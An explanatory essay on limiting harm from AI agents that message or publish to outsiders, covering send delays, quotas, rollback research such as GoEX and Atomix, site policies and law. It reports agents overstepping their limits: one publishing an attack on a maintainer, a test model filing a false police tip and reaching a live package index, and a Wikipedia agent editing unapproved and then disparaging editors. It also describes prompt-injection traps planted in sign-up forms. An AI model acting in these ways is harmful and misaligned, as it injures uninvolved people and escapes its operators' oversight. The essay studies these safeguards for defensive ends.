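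A draft stays unsent until someone sends it, whereas a timed queue sends the message unless someone stops it. Gmail's "Undo Send" is a timed queue that holds a message for five seconds by default and 30 at most, according to Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. That is long enough for a person who notices a typing error while clicking "Send", but it doesn't help an operator who is asleep.

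npm, the main public index for JavaScript packages, now offers a queue that works like a drafts folder. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains that an automated program can upload a new version, but a maintainer has to approve it with a second login factor before anyone can install it. The maintainers can limit the program's permission to staging, so that npm rejects any attempt to publish directly. Gmail has no equivalent permission for drafts. Staging a brand-new package does have one public effect, because npm immediately publishes a placeholder under the package's name.

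Recipients can also impose a delay. PyPI recommends that programmers set their installers to ignore any version less than, say, three days old, which gives researchers time to find malicious code. Urgent security fixes would also arrive three days late, so some update tools exempt them. Someone still has to examine new packages early, and in the Mythos 5 test the security company that did so was a victim.

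Releasing to a small audience first has a similar problem. The software project's maintainers could show a blog post to ten volunteers before publishing it, who would probably catch a wrong instruction. The volunteers should know they are the test audience, since otherwise the maintainers are only exposing fewer strangers to the error. An email to one person, however, can't go to a smaller audience first.

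A rehearsal would show that the assistant was about to write to every subscriber instead of one user, but not whether that user would find the message rude. It also works only if the copy of the service is kept separate from the real one. The instructions in the Mythos 5 test described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the model treated the real PyPI as part of the exercise. The operator's software should therefore determine which service a tool reaches, and a rehearsal should have no connection to the live service.

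Expiring credentials limit how long a mistake can continue. PyPI recommends short-lived tokens because a thief can use a long-lived one much later, even if nobody noticed the theft. If the agent MJ Rathbun had needed a new token every day, its operator would also have had to decide each morning whether to let it continue after it had attacked someone. But an agent can send a great deal before its token expires.

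### How many messages get out before anyone notices?

Suppose a fault makes the assistant send bad messages throughout the 12 hours when Ana isn't watching. At 50 messages an hour, it sends 600. Under the maintainers' limit of five a day, it sends only five if the software counts over any 24-hour period. If the count resets at midnight, it can send five before midnight and five after.

A delay helps because Ana can cancel whatever is still in the queue. If the assistant sends r messages an hour, Ana is away for G hours and the queue holds each message for D hours, then:

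messages released = r × (G − D), or 0 if D is longer than G

A two-hour delay reduces the 600 messages to 50 × (12 − 2) = 500. It may not reduce the five at all, because the assistant could send them all in the first minute. The table also covers a 64-hour weekend, from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday. It gives the worst case for the daily quota and assumes a steady rate for the hourly quota.

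| Quota | Gap in attention | No delay | 2-hour delay | 13-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five in any 24 hours | 12 hours | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Fifty an hour | 12 hours | 600 | 500 | 0 |
| Five in any 24 hours | 64 hours | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Fifty an hour | 64 hours | 3,200 | 3,100 | 2,550 |

The low quota limits the damage however long Ana is away. The delay prevents the damage completely if she returns before it ends, but otherwise achieves little. A 13-hour delay would be too long for answers to users whose software is crashing, but it would rarely matter for a blog post. The maintainers could use the quota for replies and the long delay for posts, and have the queue release nothing if neither of them has checked it since the post arrived.

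These figures hold only if Ana recognises the fault when she looks. Anthropic took 72 days to discover its false police tip. In that time, an agent could send 360 messages under a limit of five a day, or 86,400 under a limit of fifty an hour.

### GoEX: undo and damage confinement

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to build undo into agents. In *GoEX*, they argued that people can often judge the result of an action more easily than the code that would produce it. Their software, the Gorilla Execution Engine, carries out a model's actions first and lets the user reverse them afterwards.

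GoEX looks in a table for the call that reverses a given call to an outside service. If the table has none, a language model writes one, and GoEX records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model to be wrong at most once. A developer who needs a guarantee can fill in the table beforehand. GoEX can hold a database change open until the user accepts it, or test a reversal written by the model on a small copy of the database. It can use Git, which stores earlier versions, to reverse changes to files.

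Some actions can't be undone. For these, GoEX offers "damage confinement", which limits the harm an action could do. GoEX searches the user's request for the name of a service and supplies only that service's credentials, so an agent asked to send a Slack message can't reach the user's bank.

Patil and colleagues acknowledge that an email can't be unsent after a short time has passed. Their running example is an assistant that is meant to email the user's boss but sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. GoEX's undo can't reverse that mistake. Confinement wouldn't prevent it either, because the assistant would receive the email credential for any request about email.

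### Later systems: compensate or hold

*POLAR* (2026) describes two of GoEX's successors that improved the clean-up. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step of a job and runs these in reverse order if the job fails. STRATUS has a separate agent that keeps a list of completed actions and undoes them. A typical compensating action is cancelling a hotel room. The cancellation is itself a new action that can fail, and even if it succeeds, the hotel may keep a fee. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that compensating actions do not necessarily reverse every outside consequence.

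Other systems hold back actions they can't undo. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings immediately, because it can cancel them. It holds the email and notifies the agent that the message is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

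The researchers tested this with 500 emails from jobs that had failed or that the software had abandoned, so none of the emails should have gone out.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | 500 |
| Compensating afterwards | 400 |
| Restoring the agent's saved state and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix, holding the email | 0 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly classified | 300 |

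Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older transaction methods matched Atomix in sending none that shouldn't have, once the researchers had written special code for the email tool, so the result supports holding messages in general. Atomix doesn't check what messages contain, leaving that to others, so it would have released the AI Village's false claims about its benefits tool as soon as the job finished normally.

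The last row of the table shows how much depends on classifying actions correctly, and people disagree about how to classify them. Waghmare and Sufi drafted a reversibility rating for each of 536 tools. One of them then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Only 75 of 148 reviewed ratings matched the draft, and in another 67 cases the reviewer rated the tool as harder to reverse than in the draft. Some of the disagreement was about whether to assume that an outsider would see the change, which is the main question for a message.

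*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a whole job before it releases anything. The system changes files in a private copy and puts outgoing messages in an "effect outbox". In one example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message. Each step looks ordinary, but the system records that the message came from the logs and can block it.

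Cordon stopped all 45 simulated risky jobs before release, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14. The comparison favours Cordon because Chen and colleagues designed the jobs around risks that appear only across several steps.

Few systems offer any way to undo an action. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

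### Outside the agent's reach

*Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that software can always cut an agent's record of its work back to an earlier point but can restore the outside world only in part. Restoring only the record can lead the agent to repeat an action it has already taken. In tests for *ACRFence* (2026), a coding agent took an outside action, and the software then restored the agent to a point before that action. The agent repeated the action in all ten trials, but in none of the ten trials without a restore. An assistant restored in this way could send Chloe a second copy of an email she had already answered, unless the mail tool kept its own list of what it had sent.

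A sender also can't remove a message from the recipient's mailbox unless someone grants access. Microsoft's Exchange Online can delete a message after delivery, but for years this worked only within the sender's own organisation. Microsoft scheduled an extension to other organisations for August and September 2026 (*Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online*). The extension is off by default, and the receiving organisation has to list the senders it allows to recall messages, which are unlikely to include a stranger's agent.

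*Exchange Online Rolls Out Improved Message Recall* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2023) explains that recipients may have read or printed a message before it was successfully recalled. Exchange may also keep a copy for legal purposes. Some recipients were confused when recalled messages vanished, so Microsoft (2024) added an optional notice.

Two decades earlier, Brown and Patterson (2003) had faced the same difficulty in *Undo for Operators*, with a mail server that an administrator could rewind, repair and then use to process the lost mail again. If a faulty setting had made the server reject a message, the repaired server could still deliver it, but only if the sender hadn't yet received the final failure notice. After that, the sender might have telephoned or written to somebody else, and the server had no way to detect this. Brown and Patterson therefore delayed the final notice, typically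 by four hours, and sent a provisional one immediately so that the sender wasn't left wondering.

The maintainers would have the same problem if their assistant sent Chloe an email wrongly telling her to delete her settings file. They could remove the email from their own records and restore the assistant to its state that morning, but her file would still be gone. To help her, they would have to ask her what she did after reading the email.

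## What is owed to people who receive an agent's messages and posts?

Chloe had written to the project first, but Rob Pike and the Philadelphia police had no earlier dealings with the agents that wrote to them. An operator or an outside service grants every permission described so far, but using one can burden a recipient whom nobody asked. Recipients can protect themselves with rules and filters, and the law helps a little, but otherwise they depend on the operator.

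### May an agent decide to contact a stranger?

After the Christmas emails, Willison wrote that reaching out to a stranger "needs to remain a uniquely human decision, driven by human judgement". He objected because nobody reviewed the emails before they went out, not because the agents made false statements, since he expects agents to make mistakes. His objection would therefore apply to an accurate email too. He later called it unethical to run experiments, such as the Stockholm café, that take time from people who never opted in.

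His position is most persuasive when many operators do the same thing. Writing to a stranger takes time, which limits how many such letters a person sends. An agent removes most of that limit. If 10,000 operators each let an agent send one thank-you note a year to the same famous programmer, the programmer would get about 27 a day, even though each note takes only a minute to read.

Binksmith replied that the AI Village exists to find out how well agents perform real tasks, such as running a merchandise shop or organising an event, and that agents can't attempt these without dealing with outsiders. Gizmodo also quotes him defending the project as a way to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals. Simulations are a limited substitute, because models may behave better when they suspect a test, and a simulated charity can't show whether a real one would find an email useful. The Village's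 public logs are also useful, because companies will give agents mail accounts anyway and few will publish their logs.

Binksmith also expected the emails to waste very little time, which fits the autumn emails, since few of them arrived. The Christmas emails look worse. The Village's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email*, describes "hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers" and complaints from Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum. The number of complaints is a poor measure of how many recipients minded, because most people who dislike an email delete it without complaining.

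Agents can also interact with real people who have agreed to it. After the complaints, the Village's agents began building an opt-in platform. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo describes volunteering to help with an event the agents were organising, because she was curious and wanted to learn about model psychology. But volunteers like her are unusually patient with agents, so their reactions can't show how a busy charity would respond. Studying that requires contacting strangers, though not hundreds of them, and a human can choose each one.

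An organiser of the Village now has to approve each first contact with a person. The organisers have accepted most of what Willison asked for, and they can still study the messages they refuse. Their records could help settle the rest of the dispute, because the share of requests they refuse would show how badly agents misjudge what people want. The organisers could also run a short survey to find out whether recipients were glad to get the approved messages. If people nearly always welcomed the messages that agents rated as valuable, the case for a human decision would weaken. If people welcomed single notes but stopped reading mail from unfamiliar senders as the volume grew, Willison would be right even about pleasant emails. Binksmith gives no figures on either point.

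People can approve a message or call without thinking about the recipient. In Yan's experiment, nearly everyone approved a needless phone call to an airport. The operator can also be the wrong person to ask. Damien Charlotin, commenting on a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, argues that agents should contact third parties in some circumstances, such as whistleblowing or seeking legal advice. An agent that finds evidence of its operator's fraud can hardly ask the operator for permission to report it. But the agent can be wrong about the fraud, and an innocent person would then face an accusation that no human had checked. Charlotin has set up an address where agents can look for legal contacts. That seems better than letting agents write to any authority they choose, because whoever runs such a service has agreed to hear from agents and can plan for their errors.

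### Rules that recipients have written

Several software projects bar agents from taking part. Under Matplotlib's *Contributing guide*, agents may not open issues, propose code or comment. People are responsible for whatever they submit and must fully understand any AI output they use. The form for proposing code includes a request to disclose any use of AI, and the maintainers may ban people whose use of it harms the project. The stated aim is to preserve the core developers' limited time.

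The requirement to understand the code matters more than the ban on agents. In an interview with Weiss (2026), *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh says that low-quality contributions have multiplied several times over, and that most still come from people using chatbots or agents. A rule that excluded only autonomous agents would miss those contributions.

The *AI Policy* of NumPy, another Python library, similarly requires a person to check and submit generated code. Contributors also may not let AI speak for them in discussions, except to translate or correct grammar. Scientific Python publishes model policies for other projects to copy, including one with the rule "Autonomous agents may not contribute." The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy* likewise bars people from using agents to automate contributions. The Carpentries' staff received one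 of the Village's thank-you emails, but the policy doesn't cover it because the email wasn't a contribution.

Wikipedia has a longer history with automated editors and allows them under set conditions. Under its bot policy as of May 2024, an operator had to request approval for each task, and volunteers usually allowed a short supervised trial first. The bot needed its own account, clearly labelled as automated, with a page that prominently identified the operator's account. The operator had to repair any damage and answer questions promptly and politely, without using the bot's account to reply. The policy encouraged operators of bots that delivered notices to let recipients opt out. Operators could also set up a page that let other editors switch the bot off.

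In March 2026, Wikipedia's editors adopted a stricter rule that bars the use of language models to generate text for new or existing articles, though editors may use them to refine their own writing (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026) adds that translation is still allowed. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said in AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says* that agents might be useful for alerting editors to obscure news, but that Wikipedia wouldn't let them edit directly.

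An agent called TomWikiAssist had tested the older rules earlier that month. According to Gizmodo, the agent said that its operator told it to edit Wikipedia, but that it chose the articles itself and no person approved the changes. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes what followed. Volunteers recognised its writing as AI-generated, and the agent then admitted what it was. One editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger safety features in Claude, the model it ran on, and the agent fell silent. Another editor blocked the account. The string didn't work when someone tried it again later, and an editor found evidence that the operator had changed the agent's code in between. The agent accused the editors of harassment and then criticised them on its own blog, as MJ Rathbun had criticised Shambaugh.

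The older rules also focused on bots that edit very fast. TomWikiAssist edited at about human speed, and some editors doubted that an agent like that would be caught under the rules if it didn't reveal itself.

### Sites that turn agents away

In September 2026, Schneier published two emails whose senders claimed to be autonomous agents, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. He conceded that people might have written them. The second email surveyed Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion sites. Of the 477 sites that responded, 257 required an application to join, and eight had put an instruction for language models into the form. The largest of the eight tells bots to ignore everything above and give the answer to 24 + 24. Another hides its instruction in characters that people can't see.

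These traps, like the string that silenced TomWikiAssist, are prompt injections used by the recipient. They work only on agents that follow instructions in whatever they read. Developers are trying to remove that weakness because attackers exploit it, so the traps will give sites less protection as defences improve.

In the first email, an AI agent complained that sites treat honest agents no better than dishonest ones. It said its operator had given it 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 and had forbidden it to claim to be human if sincerely asked. It declared itself an AI at the start of every post, but puzzles that screen out bots, distrust of its network address and minimum account ages still stopped it. It argued that bots that want to be labelled have no channel for doing so, and that every incentive therefore favours concealment.

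Wikipedia's approval process is such a channel, but a person has to apply and answer for the bot. No site owes an agent admission without that. The incentive to hide still remains, since TomWikiAssist admitted it was an agent and lost its account, while an agent that hides successfully keeps editing. Commenters on Schneier's post suggested that agents could pay a tiny fee or solve a computing puzzle to get in. Either would discourage bulk mail, as postage does, but wouldn't show whether anyone wanted the message.

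An operator can comply with most of these rules before the agent starts.

| Recipient's rule | What the operator can do beforehand |
|---|---|
| Matplotlib and NumPy accept code only from people | Withhold permission to write there, and have someone who understands the fix submit it |
| Wikipedia approves each automated task | Apply before the first edit |
| Wikipedia bars generated article text | Withhold permission to edit articles, and pass useful news to an editor |
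| A site screens its applicants | Have the agent stop at the form, and let a person ask the site's administrator |
| A private person has published no rule | Assume the answer is no until a person decides otherwise |

The last row covers Pike, who had no reason to publish a policy on thank-you notes. For software projects, the safest default is to let an agent write only where its operator has read the rules and found that they allow it. Weiss notes that Matplotlib already required a human contributor when MJ Rathbun proposed its change. An operator who had read and followed that rule would have prevented the dispute.

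### What the law covers

An operator can't expect to escape liability by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly answered that customers could claim the reduction after travelling. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for its statements. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

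The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it depended on the airline's duty of care to a customer and on Moffatt's reasonable reliance on the answer. If the maintainers' assistant told Chloe to delete her settings file, she could make a similar argument, though the maintainers of a free project might deny that they owed her the same duty. A charity that merely read a false endorsement would have a much weaker claim.

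In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 governs email whose main purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service. The sender doesn't need the recipient's consent in advance, but must use accurate header information and an honest subject line, identify the message as an advertisement, and include a postal address and a way to opt out. The sender has ten business days to honour an opt-out. The Act covers anyone who sends such mail or has it sent, so it still applies to people who use an agent to send it. Guessing addresses by automatically combining names and letters makes a violation more serious. The Federal Trade Commission, other public authorities and internet providers can enforce the Act, but recipients can't sue under it.

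These rules cover a sales agent's emails, but not the note to Pike, which advertised nothing. Americans are therefore entitled to an opt-out and a postal address when an agent sends them advertising, but not when it sends other unwanted messages, such as praise. European rules on marketing are stricter and generally require a private individual's consent before the message is sent.

The European Union's AI Act adds a duty of disclosure, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Under Article 50, a company that provides an AI system intended to interact directly with people must design it so that they learn they are dealing with AI no later than their first interaction, unless this is already obvious. Open-source software isn't exempt. A separate duty covers AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes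 editorial responsibility for it.

Disclosing that a sender is an AI gives recipients only part of what they want to know. The email to Pike included a notice that he was dealing with an AI system, and he was still furious. Shambaugh told Weiss that MJ Rathbun's profile also identified it as an agent, but Shambaugh couldn't tell from this whose agent it was.

No court appears to have ruled on a libel that an agent wrote and published by itself. In the nearest case, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors and because the journalist hadn't believed the claim. People who read an agent's post on a public website may have seen no such warning. American libel law generally requires at least negligence, so a court would probably have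 to decide whether letting an agent publish posts about named people without anyone reading them first is negligent.

Shambaugh's case wouldn't settle this, because he doesn't consider the post libellous. He told Weiss that its false statements weren't seriously damaging. Some of the damaging statements were technically true, he said, but they would reflect badly on him only if he had rejected a person's work on those grounds.

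No court appears to have ruled on an agent's false report to the police either. Pennsylvania makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing one has none. The murder tip fits that description well, except that no human at Anthropic knew of it until September. The offence depends on what a person knows, so a prosecutor would struggle to apply it to a company whose model made up the tip during an automated test.

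### Who answers, and how to make it stop

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes systems outside the model to shape how agents deal with other people, including ways to attribute an agent's actions to a particular person or legal entity. The table applies attribution and three related ideas to two cases.

| What a recipient needs | MJ Rathbun's post | The Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| A named operator | None, even after the operator came forward | None; the name field was empty |
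| A contact address that a person reads | None; Shambaugh had to appeal in public | None, although the tip asked the police to get in touch |
| A way to make the agent stop | None | None |
| Prompt notice | The operator came forward after six days | Anthropic told the police after 81 or 82 days |

Shambaugh told Weiss that to identify MJ Rathbun's operator, someone would have to subpoena GitHub for an email address, subpoena Google about that address, and hope that led to a person. He worries that courts that take years to decide one case can't cope with agents that can harass many people at once.

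Publishing every operator's name would create other problems. TomWikiAssist gave the full name of its alleged operator without being asked. The Wikipedian points out that an agent might reveal a real identity or make one up, and Wikipedia strictly protects its users' identities. A company can reasonably put its name on every message. For a private operator, a pseudonym and a working address might be enough, provided the service that hosts the agent has verified who the operator is. Recipients need the address to get a post corrected, but they would need the legal name mainly if they wanted to sue.

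The two maintainers could end every email with a line such as "An AI system wrote this for Ana and Ben, who maintain the project", followed by an address that one of them reads and an offer to stop emailing. If Chloe opts out, the mail tool should add her to a list and block any later messages the model writes to her. The list has to cover all the project's agents and accounts, or the assistant might post its next question to her on the issue tracker.

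A contact address is more dependable than the string that Wikipedia's editors used, which failed after the operator changed the agent's code, but it still depends on an honest operator. MJ Rathbun's operator let the agent continue after its attack on Shambaugh, so a contact address might have achieved nothing, and Shambaugh would then have needed GitHub to suspend the account.

The Philadelphia police complained about delay, most of which came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. Telling the police on the day of discovery would have saved only the last nine or ten days, while a daily check of every form the model had submitted would have prevented nearly all of the delay. Nine or ten days is still slow for a one-paragraph warning. Anthropic had sent notices about the intrusions in its cybersecurity tests four days after it began reviewing the records.

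Notifying people about what an agent did sends them another message they didn't ask for, so it isn't always a kindness. A charity that might rely on a false endorsement needs a correction, and a company whose passwords an agent has copied needs a warning within hours. Pike didn't need a second email from the Village apologising for the first. The operator has to judge each case, which requires a record of what its agent sent and to whom.
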